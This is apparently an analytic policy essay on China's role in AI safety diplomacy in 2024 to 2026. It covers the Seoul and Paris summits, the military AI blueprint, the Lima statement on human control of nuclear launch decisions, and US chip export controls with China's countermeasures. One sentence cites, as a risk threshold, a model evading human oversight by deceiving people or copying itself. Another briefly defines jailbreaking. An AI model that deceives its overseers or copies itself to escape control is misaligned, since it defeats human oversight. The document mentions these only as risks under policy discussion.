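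The July resolution is better evidence of China's diplomatic reach than of its commitment to AI safety. China's support for the American resolution in March is better evidence of that commitment, because China endorsed testing and incident reporting in a text it had not drafted, five months after the October 2023 chip rules.

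## What China did not sign or join in 2024

China supported both of the UN's general resolutions on AI in 2024. But it did not sign the ministerial statement of the Seoul AI summit in May or a set of principles for military AI in September, although it had signed the equivalent texts in 2023. In November, the United States and nine partners launched a network of AI safety institutes without China. These absences are the strongest evidence that China's participation in AI safety efforts narrowed under the chip controls, but not all of them were China's decision.

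| Text or body | Supporters | Was China there? | Could China have joined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul leaders' statement on safety institutes, 21 May | 10 countries and the EU | No | No, it had no invitation |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Very probably |
| Blueprint on military AI, 10 September | 61 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 21 November | 9 countries and the EU | No | Unclear |

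### The Seoul AI summit

South Korea and Britain hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, a week after the Geneva dialogue. National leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. As at Bletchley, the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. China therefore could not join the leaders' agreement on cooperation between safety institutes, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024).

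China attended the ministers' meeting. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists it among the governments that took part but not among those that adopted the statement. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, China joined the day's discussions on AI safety, and Chinese academics and companies also attended.

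The UK government's official record of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists 20 governments. China was the only one that did not sign the ministerial statement; India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among those that did. Eight governments not on the list also signed, so the hosts were evidently willing to accept signatures from almost any government. China could very probably have signed, though no published document shows that the hosts asked it to.

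The statement went further than the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories agreed to work with AI companies on thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. Their examples included a model that could help non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to discuss proposals at the next summit, in France.

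Beijing does not seem to have explained why it did not sign. The thresholds are a more likely reason than the description of the dangers. By signing, China would have accepted a process for deciding which models are too dangerous, in a series of summits whose hosts had twice left it out of the leaders' sessions. It can hardly have objected to the description, since it had already signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned catastrophic harm and loss of control.

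Other Chinese participants went further than their government. Zhipu signed the summit's separate safety pledges for AI companies. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told the ministers' session that governments should agree on red lines and build a testing network covering "the key hubs of frontier AI development". He said a government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were already testing models for cybersecurity threats and jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

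### The blueprint on military AI

China sent a government delegation to the second summit on military AI, held in Seoul on 9 and 10 September, and joined the ministerial discussion, but did not endorse the resulting "Blueprint for Action". Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reports that 61 countries endorsed it. South Korea hosted the summit with the Netherlands, Britain, Kenya and Singapore, and participants came from 96 countries and regions, according to CISS (2024), a security research centre at Tsinghua University that sent its own experts.

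China was one of 30 countries at the summit that stayed out, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*. So some governments probably had reasons unrelated to US chip controls on China.

The blueprint was not legally binding, but it was more specific than the statement China had signed in The Hague in 2023. It included a warning against using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction, including to terrorist groups, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. It also affirmed that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. The headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) suggests that China refused because of the nuclear passage. This is doubtful, because Xi agreed to much the same principle with Biden two months later.

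China's own accounts of the summit do not explain its decision not to back the blueprint. Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the delegation. He urged the major powers in particular to use military AI prudently, respect other countries' security concerns and prevent an arms race, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). The newspaper accused Reuters and other foreign media of having "hyped" the decision.

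The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China had attended the summit "upon invitation" and listed its principles for AI, but she did not mention the blueprint or chips (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). Fox News (2024) noted that she gave no reason for withholding support. A few questions earlier, Mao had accused the United States of trying to "contain Hong Kong's development" through a bill on the city's trade offices, but she did not use similar language to explain China's position at the summit.

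Two months later, the UN committee on disarmament voted on another military AI text from some of the same sponsors. The resolution, submitted by the Netherlands and South Korea, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI and encouraged states to share knowledge with developing countries. The committee approved it on 6 November by 165 votes to 2, with six abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. China was not among the eight countries that opposed it or abstained.

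Before the committee voted, China's representative complained about export controls. He said some countries claimed that the controls covered less than 1 per cent of world trade, but that this share could include the cutting-edge equipment poorer countries needed to catch up. The UN's summary does not record him mentioning AI chips or the United States, and his remarks fitted another draft listed for that day, on the peaceful uses of technology. China still let the military AI resolution pass at the same meeting. The voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) shows that China voted for it in the full Assembly on 24 December, three weeks after the next major round of chip controls.

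China had said in The Hague that this work belonged at the UN, and its votes are consistent with that preference. But it did not support every UN text. It abstained on an Austrian resolution about autonomous weapons, which can attack without human intervention, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). So did 14 other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Ukraine. Human Rights Watch notes that many of these countries are investing heavily in military AI. China was probably cautious in Seoul partly because it wanted to keep its options open there too.

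Neither China nor the United States endorsed the text of the third military AI summit, held in Spain in February 2026, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) and the list of endorsers in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The United States had supported the UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against the 2025 version, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

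The fullest Chinese explanation for staying out comes from Jin Liang, a journalist at the newspaper Beijing Daily, and concerns the 2026 text. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises the article. Jin argues that China found phrases such as "responsible use" too vague, feared that the rules would entrench Western "technological hegemony", and wanted room to develop its own military AI. The complaint about hegemony resembles what Chinese officials say about chip controls, but the summary does not mention the controls.

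### The network of AI safety institutes

China was not a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched at the Seoul summit in May. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists the founders as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The members first met in San Francisco on 21 November. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence" because it had attended the Bletchley summit.

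It is unclear whether anyone asked China to join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network grew out of the leaders' agreement in Seoul, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that Kenya joined without having signed the agreement, while Germany and Italy signed it and were not among the initial members. The organisers could therefore have invited other countries that had not signed. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a think-tank paper written before the first meeting, treated the "possible inclusion of China" as an open question.

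China also lacked an obvious body to send, because it had no official safety institute. Its safety association did not appear until 2025, after what the Carnegie Endowment describes as years of work by influential Chinese policy figures. But Tse had told the ministers in Seoul about Chinese organisations that were already testing models, so the lack of an institute was probably not decisive.

If the chip dispute kept China out of anything in 2024, it was most likely the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the reluctance would have been mostly on the American side. The network was meant for technical cooperation on safety, which is much harder for rivals than signing principles. The US Commerce Department, which co-hosted the network's San Francisco meeting, also ran the chip controls.

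### Two suspensions over Taiwan

When Beijing has broken off talks to punish Washington, it has said so publicly. Within days of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, the foreign ministry announced that it was cancelling talks between regional military commanders and between defence department heads, as well as talks on military safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, illegal drugs, criminal investigations, transnational crime and the return of illegal immigrants, according to OPB's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* (2022).

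In July 2024, China halted nuclear arms control talks with the United States. Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that repeated US arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the talks and that the United States was fully responsible (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). The two governments had met once, in November 2023, and Washington wanted another round (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024).

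The AI dialogue was in almost the same position as the nuclear talks that summer, with one meeting held and a second under discussion. On 17 July China publicly rejected another round of nuclear talks, but by the end of August it had agreed to another round on AI. The second AI meeting never took place under Biden, but China did not announce a refusal or blame the chip controls for the delay.

Taiwan may not be the only reason China stopped the nuclear talks. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US*, argues that Lin's full explanation and the disappointing results of earlier talks point to other motives. Still, Lin's statement makes clear that China stopped the talks deliberately and wanted Washington to know it.

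China does not appear to have announced any comparable suspension over chips. It responded to the major chip controls of 2022 and 2023 with protests, a World Trade Organization complaint and trade measures, and it sent delegations to both Seoul summits. The comparison is limited because Taiwan matters more to Beijing than any trade dispute, and officials could sign less because of the chip controls without saying so. But an unexplained refusal would put little pressure on Washington, which could not know that easing the controls would bring China back.

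### The gap between chip rounds

China declined both Seoul texts between the second major round of BIS chip controls, in October 2023, and the next, in December 2024. It declined the ministerial statement seven months after the second round and the military blueprint nearly 11 months after it. China had endorsed The Hague statement four months after the first round and signed the Bletchley Declaration 15 days after the second. Refusals provoked by new chip rules should have come soon after the rules, so this timing suggests that the rules did not provoke them.

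The Huawei licence decision and the new tariffs of May 2024 came closer in time to the first refusal and may have worsened relations. But China still attended the Geneva talks that month, and it accepted American sponsorship of its UN resolution even after the investment proposal in June.

The chip controls could also have affected China's decisions gradually. The October 2023 rules stayed in force throughout 2024, and their effects probably grew as Chinese companies used up their stockpiled chips. The timing cannot rule out that resentment built up without any new announcement. However, this explanation would also have to fit with China's support for the American resolution in March and the military AI resolution in December.

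A simpler explanation is that both Seoul documents were more demanding than their 2023 predecessors, moving from broad principles towards thresholds for dangerous models and specific warnings about weapons. China had been willing to sign general statements at Western-led summits, and may have become more careful once those summits began to work out the details. The chip controls could have added to its distrust of the hosts, but the changes in the texts were reason enough to hesitate.

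## The nuclear control statement and the December 2024 chip rules

On 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in Lima, Peru, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They met during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI. On 2 December BIS issued its third major round of chip controls, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

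### The wording in Washington and Beijing

According to the White House readout, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence before this in the readout is about the risks of AI systems, AI safety and international cooperation, and the next is about the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

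*An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a spokesperson's account from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains all three points in almost the same words, which suggests that officials had settled the text in advance. After the Geneva dialogue, by contrast, each government had published its own complaint and left out the other's.

The White House readout mentions AI only in the sentences around the one on nuclear weapons, while the Chinese account covers nuclear weapons and military AI in a single sentence. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the link to AI explicit by describing human control "instead of AI".

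Xi also objected to American technology controls at the meeting, and Biden defended them. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that the administration would support its chip policy until the end of its term. China therefore had no reason to expect the nuclear statement to lead to looser controls.

### Launch decisions and everything before them

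Before a leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, sensors scan for incoming missiles, analysts interpret the data, and planners prepare options. The Lima wording clearly covers only the leader's decision.

| Stage | What AI might do | Clearly covered at Lima? |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Identify a satellite or radar signal as a missile attack | No |
| Intelligence | Track an opponent's mobile missiles and submarines | No |
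| Planning | Draw up and rank possible responses | No |
| Decision | Choose to launch | Yes |

AI may pose the greater danger in these earlier stages. A leader who makes the final decision personally could still rely on a false warning or a poor list of options. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI could leave commanders with less time to think and a list of responses generated by an algorithm. It describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems.

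AI could also make a nuclear power less confident that its weapons would survive an attack. The Washington Times (2024) reports testimony to a congressional commission that AI could process enough sensor data to find mobile missiles and submarines. Chinese military writers have raised the same worry about China's forces. A government that expects to lose its weapons has more reason to use them early, even if humans make the decision.

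AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites a study that found AI unlikely to have a material effect on nuclear command, since these systems have used automation for decades without giving machines autonomy. But the Lima wording would allow much wider use of AI in warning and planning if either military wanted it.

The presidents also did not define "human control". Governments have argued over the idea for years in talks on autonomous weapons, and their interpretations differ widely, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. The definition matters for systems like the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", which could reportedly launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders were dead. If a leader switched on such a system during a crisis, governments might disagree about whether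 the leader had made the launch decision or delegated it to the machine.

Even American and Chinese specialists who meet regularly have not tried to agree on one vocabulary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that experts from Brookings, a US think tank, and Tsinghua University chose to write parallel American and Chinese glossaries so each side could see what the other meant.

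Neither government's account mentions inspections, reporting or a body to follow up. Verification would be difficult in any case because, as Sullivan pointed out in 2026, software leaves no signature like that of a missile or warhead. MacCarthy and Schonander call the statement a mutual declaration rather than a formal agreement, and argue that neither country's restraint depended on the other's.

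### How Beijing came to agree

The United States had wanted a similar statement at Woodside in November 2023. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes a New York Times report that the two governments set up no formal talks on AI in nuclear command, and that Sullivan would instead keep discussing the issue with Wang Yi. The United States had already committed to human control, so it was asking China to match an existing American policy.

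In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, who had led the US delegation in Geneva, said publicly that China did not agree with the American position. The Washington Times reports that Chinese officials rejected limits on AI in their nuclear forces during the Geneva dialogue. Chhabra also said that the AI talks were not a place to negotiate "technology protection measures", which would include the chip controls.

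At Lima a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing's position had changed. He replied that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now, and left reporters to "fill in the gaps". In 2026 he said the negotiation had taken more than a year because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

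China's position on issuing a joint statement with the United States probably changed more than its position on human control of nuclear weapons. It had called for human control of weapons since 2021, and there is no sign that it ever planned to let AI order a nuclear strike. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly think the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, not the policy. This view is hard to reconcile with the rejection Chhabra described, unless Chinese officials in Geneva were refusing to adopt an American text rather than opposing human control.

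The narrower wording of the Lima statement may also have made agreement easier. The Seoul blueprint called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons (quoted in Fortune, 2024), which could include warning and planning. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use them. China may therefore have had a real objection to the nuclear passage in Seoul and still been able to accept the Lima version two months later.

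### The chip rules of 2 December

The new controls mainly targeted China's ability to make its own AI chips. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of chipmaking software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor, with far more connections than ordinary memory. AI chips need it because they often spend more time waiting for data than calculating. To produce each small piece of a language model's text, the chip usually has to read nearly all the numbers the model learned in training.

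If those numbers fill 60 gigabytes and the memory delivers 3,000 gigabytes a second, each reading takes 60 ÷ 3,000 = 0.02 seconds, so the chip can produce at most 50 pieces of text a second for one user. With memory ten times slower, the limit is five, however fast the processor is. A Chinese company could therefore design a good processor and still end up with a poor AI chip without fast memory.

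BIS required a licence for memory stacks with more than two gigabytes a second of bandwidth per square millimetre of area. All the high-bandwidth memory then in production exceeded that limit. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, made most of this memory, and BIS applied the licence requirement to their products through the foreign direct product rule.

The limit did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor that was legal to export. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20 in China, while Huawei and other Chinese designers lost legal access to the memory they needed for competing chips. This gave Chinese officials an obvious reason to see the controls as an attempt to keep China dependent, although BIS justified them by citing the military uses of advanced AI.

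The equipment rules and the Entity List additions both targeted China's chipmaking industry. The listed organisations included chip factories, Chinese makers of chipmaking tools, and investment firms that BIS accused of helping Beijing acquire chip technology. Earlier rounds of controls had limited China's purchases of foreign tools. By listing Chinese toolmakers, BIS also made it harder for them to get the foreign parts they needed to build substitutes for those tools.

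### China's reply on 3 December

The Chinese commerce ministry responded the next day by banning, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States. It also prohibited sales of dual-use goods to American military users and promised stricter checks on graphite exports. Companies in other countries that passed the banned materials to American buyers could also face penalties.

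Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in specialised chips, fibre optics and infrared equipment, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. China produced almost all the world's gallium and was the largest supplier of the other two. It already required licences to export the three minerals to any country, and in December it banned exports to the United States alone.

China had also just strengthened its legal basis for such measures. New regulations on dual-use exports took effect in December 2024, according to the government white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). The ban resembled the American controls much more closely than China's protests and trade complaint of 2022 had, because each country was now withholding materials or technology that the other's industries needed.

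On the same day, four Chinese industry associations representing internet, car, semiconductor and telecoms companies warned that American chips were no longer safe or reliable and urged their members to buy elsewhere. The associations could not forbid purchases, but their warnings came so close together that they looked coordinated. A week after the American announcement, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia.

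China retaliated through its trade agencies, where it could withhold exports and later offer to restore them. It did not disown the Lima statement or announce that it was suspending the AI dialogue, and three weeks later it voted for the UN resolution on military AI. In November 2025 it suspended the mineral ban for a year as part of that autumn's trade truce.

Withdrawing the nuclear statement would have been a poor way for China to retaliate. It would have suggested that AI might one day control China's nuclear weapons, which would have alarmed other governments without putting pressure on BIS. Suspending the AI dialogue would have been easier to explain, but the Biden administration had seven weeks left and no second meeting was scheduled. China may have left the safety channel alone because it wanted to protect it, but there was also very little activity to suspend.

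### What China has said since

The clearest evidence of the statement's standing in China is the government's white paper from a year later, November 2025. It repeats that humans must bear ultimate responsibility for military AI and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, but it mentions neither the Lima meeting nor AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The omission is noticeable because the white paper recounts other joint nuclear statements, including a 1998 US–China declaration that the two countries would not target their nuclear weapons at each other. The omission may reflect a preference for principles that China presented as its own, or worse relations with the United States, which the white paper repeatedly criticizes as "a certain country". It is not a retreat, since the broader rule on weapons systems would include nuclear missiles.

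The white paper also describes Chinese nuclear command as highly centralised, with units acting strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body. China says it is improving its early warning, command and control, and rapid response, but does not explain what part AI will play in them. SIPRI (2026) finds that AI is already enhancing China's command and surveillance functions, while Chinese experts worry that it could speed up escalation or lead to nuclear use.

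The two governments did little to follow up on the statement in 2025. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no further talks had followed by May 2026. CNAS urged Trump to reaffirm human control and have working-level officials discuss AI in nuclear operations.

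China again called for human control in 2026, though in more general terms. In June its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should stay under human control, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" in September, around the time of a summit in Washington.

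Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI safety at their Washington summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mills describes this as an agreement to continue a dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents, with no binding commitments. Two months later, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) still found that governments had made no formal commitment to renounce AI launch decisions. China has kept the principle in its policy, but the two countries have not turned the Lima statement into anything firmer.

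### Whether the pledge cost China anything

Critics can fairly say that Xi gave up nothing he wanted. AI Frontiers points out that only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, has the authority to launch China's nuclear weapons, and that authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to delegate such decisions. Perry World House likewise considers AI control of launch decisions relatively easy for governments to reject. Even Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of either country giving AI control of its weapons.

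He defended the statement by saying that the two governments had never made it together before and had to "start somewhere". He thought it would be dangerous in the longer term if two nuclear powers that also lead in AI could not agree on anything about either technology. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the statement the most significant advance in otherwise modest talks. Shanahan, a retired US general, cites it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) as evidence of a growing international consensus.

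The long negotiation suggests that China gave up something diplomatically by making the pledge, though probably nothing militarily. If China had seen no downside, it could have agreed in Geneva. But a government may save an easy concession for a meeting where its leader can take credit, and the only detailed account of the negotiation comes from Sullivan, who has a reason to stress how hard it was.

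In September 2026, American and Chinese experts published proposals that go further. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would prohibit AI from attacking those systems autonomously. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas, which would limit operations that their militaries might want to carry out.

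## The January 2025 chip rules and the Paris summit

Joe Biden's administration issued its last chip controls in the week before he left office. On 13 January 2025 BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days later it put the Chinese AI developer Zhipu on the Entity List and ordered chip factories to check their customers more closely. Less than a month later, China sent a vice-premier to the AI Action Summit in Paris and, unlike the United States and Britain, signed the closing statement.

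### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

Earlier rounds of controls had restricted sales to China and to countries through which chips might reach it. The diffusion rule covered the whole world, in three tiers (Makaryan, 2025, *Policy Highlights, Week of January 13, 2025*).

| Tier | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | No restrictions |
| Most other countries | Licences presumed approved up to a national cap, then refused |
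| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China | Licences presumed denied, whatever the quantity |

The cap was equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips per country, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap, though China could not use this exemption.

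Companies could also exceed the caps by qualifying as trusted operators. A company based in the United States or a close ally could apply once and then build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any other single country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

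The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy. Exporters would need a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations to many countries. BIS exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Washington was reportedly considering such limits in the month of the Geneva dialogue. Chinese officials who suspected then that American safety concerns would turn into export controls were right.

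The rule changed less for China than its scale suggests, because BIS already had a presumption of denial for licences to export advanced chips there. The new rule was mainly meant to close indirect routes, such as smuggling and the use of foreign data centres to train Chinese models. Countries in the middle tier had more to lose, and part of China's reply seemed aimed at them. China's commerce ministry called the rule a "flagrant violation" of international trade rules, according to DW's *US places fresh export restrictions on AI chips*. The foreign ministry added that AI should not become "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy", as Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025) reports. China had made much the same case for equal access in its UN resolution of July 2024.

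The caps never restricted anyone, because on 13 May, before companies had to comply with them, the Trump administration told BIS officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", a criticism similar to Beijing's.

BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips the same day. It relied on an existing rule, General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item knowing that it is involved in a breach of US export controls. BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably designed their advanced AI chips with American software or made them on equipment derived from American technology. Sending the design to the factory, or the finished chip back to the designer, therefore probably required a US licence. If nobody had obtained one, anyone who later used the chip could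 also be breaking the law.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that by 16 May BIS had published an updated press release, which warned only of "risks". The bureau's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and warns of penalties up to imprisonment for people "in the United States and abroad". It exempts those who obtain a chip only to analyse it. In principle, the guidance still applied to a Chinese company using a Chinese chip in China, so withdrawing the diffusion rule was hardly a concession to Beijing.

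### Foundry checks and the listing of Zhipu

The May announcement left the other two January measures in place. One of them followed a breach of the earlier controls. Malay Mail (2025) reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had produced a chip for the Chinese company Sophgo that ended up illegally in a Huawei AI processor. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that foundries work from their customers' designs and can find it hard to tell which export rules apply to a chip.

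BIS therefore now presumes that any advanced logic chip a foundry wants to export is a restricted data-centre chip. The foundry can overcome this presumption if a designer whom BIS trusts attests that the chip falls below the performance limit. Otherwise, either an approved packaging company or the foundry itself must verify the number of transistors in the finished chip. The foundry can do this only if it packages the chip outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The presumption was probably the most damaging of the January measures for Chinese chip designers, because it made it much harder to order a powerful chip from a foreign foundry under a false description.

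BIS added 27 organisations to the Entity List, including Sophgo and Zhipu. It accused a group of these companies, including Zhipu, of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis (Cash, 2025, *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*).

Zhipu had signed the Seoul summit's safety pledges, and MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would have effects beyond business. The listing did not visibly deter other Chinese companies. Two start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the same pledges just before the Paris summit, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. Their signatures may not mean much, since AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in October 2025 that no Chinese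 signatory had fulfilled the pledges and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

### The Paris statement

France hosted the summit on 10 and 11 February. Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier and member of the Communist Party's Politburo, attended as Xi Jinping's special representative. He far outranked Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister who had gone to Bletchley. Zhang said China was willing to work with other countries to "promote development, safeguard security" and share the achievements of AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese Vice-Premier* (2025). Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events, described the government delegation as "quite low-key" despite its rank.

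About 100 people had met at the Bletchley summit to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. The French government invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries and wanted to talk about investment and opportunity, as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explains. The closing statement, signed by 61 countries and regional blocs, dealt mainly with access to AI, its effects on jobs and the environment, and international cooperation. The signatories agreed to launch a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study the labour market.

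The Paris signatories added little on safety to what the earlier summits had produced. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity". At Bletchley, China and the other signatories had warned of catastrophic harm, loss of control and the misuse of biotechnology. The Paris signatories gave no comparable warning and did not take up the plan made at Seoul to set thresholds for dangerous models.

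The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks from AI, urged governments not to sign the summit's statement. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Debate about frontier risks continued mostly at side events, where Yoshua Bengio presented the first International AI Safety Report, the scientific review commissioned at Bletchley.

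The two best-known refusals, by Britain and the United States, had different causes. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The United States gave no immediate reason, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, but it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that America would work with partners on AI, but not with authoritarian regimes that "weaponize" it for censorship and surveillance. Digital Watch's *China looks to build consensus on AI at Global Summit* notes that the US delegation reportedly included no technical staff from the American AI Safety Institute.

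Britain objected to the statement partly because it was too weak on security. China signed a text about inclusive development, which had been its main theme at the UN for months, and the text placed no binding requirements on Chinese AI companies. The list of signatories therefore does not show that China now cared more about AI safety than Britain did.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

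China also used the summit to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association, at an event in Paris on 11 February. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises China's State Council, chaired the event and introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, responsible for representing the country in talks with the others. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance reported in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) that the association had the Chinese government's support.

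DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight founding members:

- Universities: Tsinghua and Peking University.
- Government-linked research bodies: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the China Center for Information Industry Development, and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- AI laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

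Britain and the United States had created new offices inside government, but China, which had no single state laboratory for testing advanced models, linked existing institutions. The association's Chinese name translates as a research "network" for AI development and safety, and the word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. AI Frontiers describes the structure as a practical compromise that spared the government from choosing among rival institutions that all claimed expertise.

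The association's founding document goes further than the Paris statement. It calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival, and for cooperation to keep terrorists from misusing the technology. It also proposes combining work at the UN with coordination among safety institutes. The Chinese government backs the association, but that backing does not commit it to these proposals.

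In July 2025 the association hosted panels at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Chinese and foreign experts discussed ways to verify AI agreements and the risks of AI agents. It also reissued the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024, and the new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models had drawn worldwide attention that January, had signed the first version but did not sign the second.

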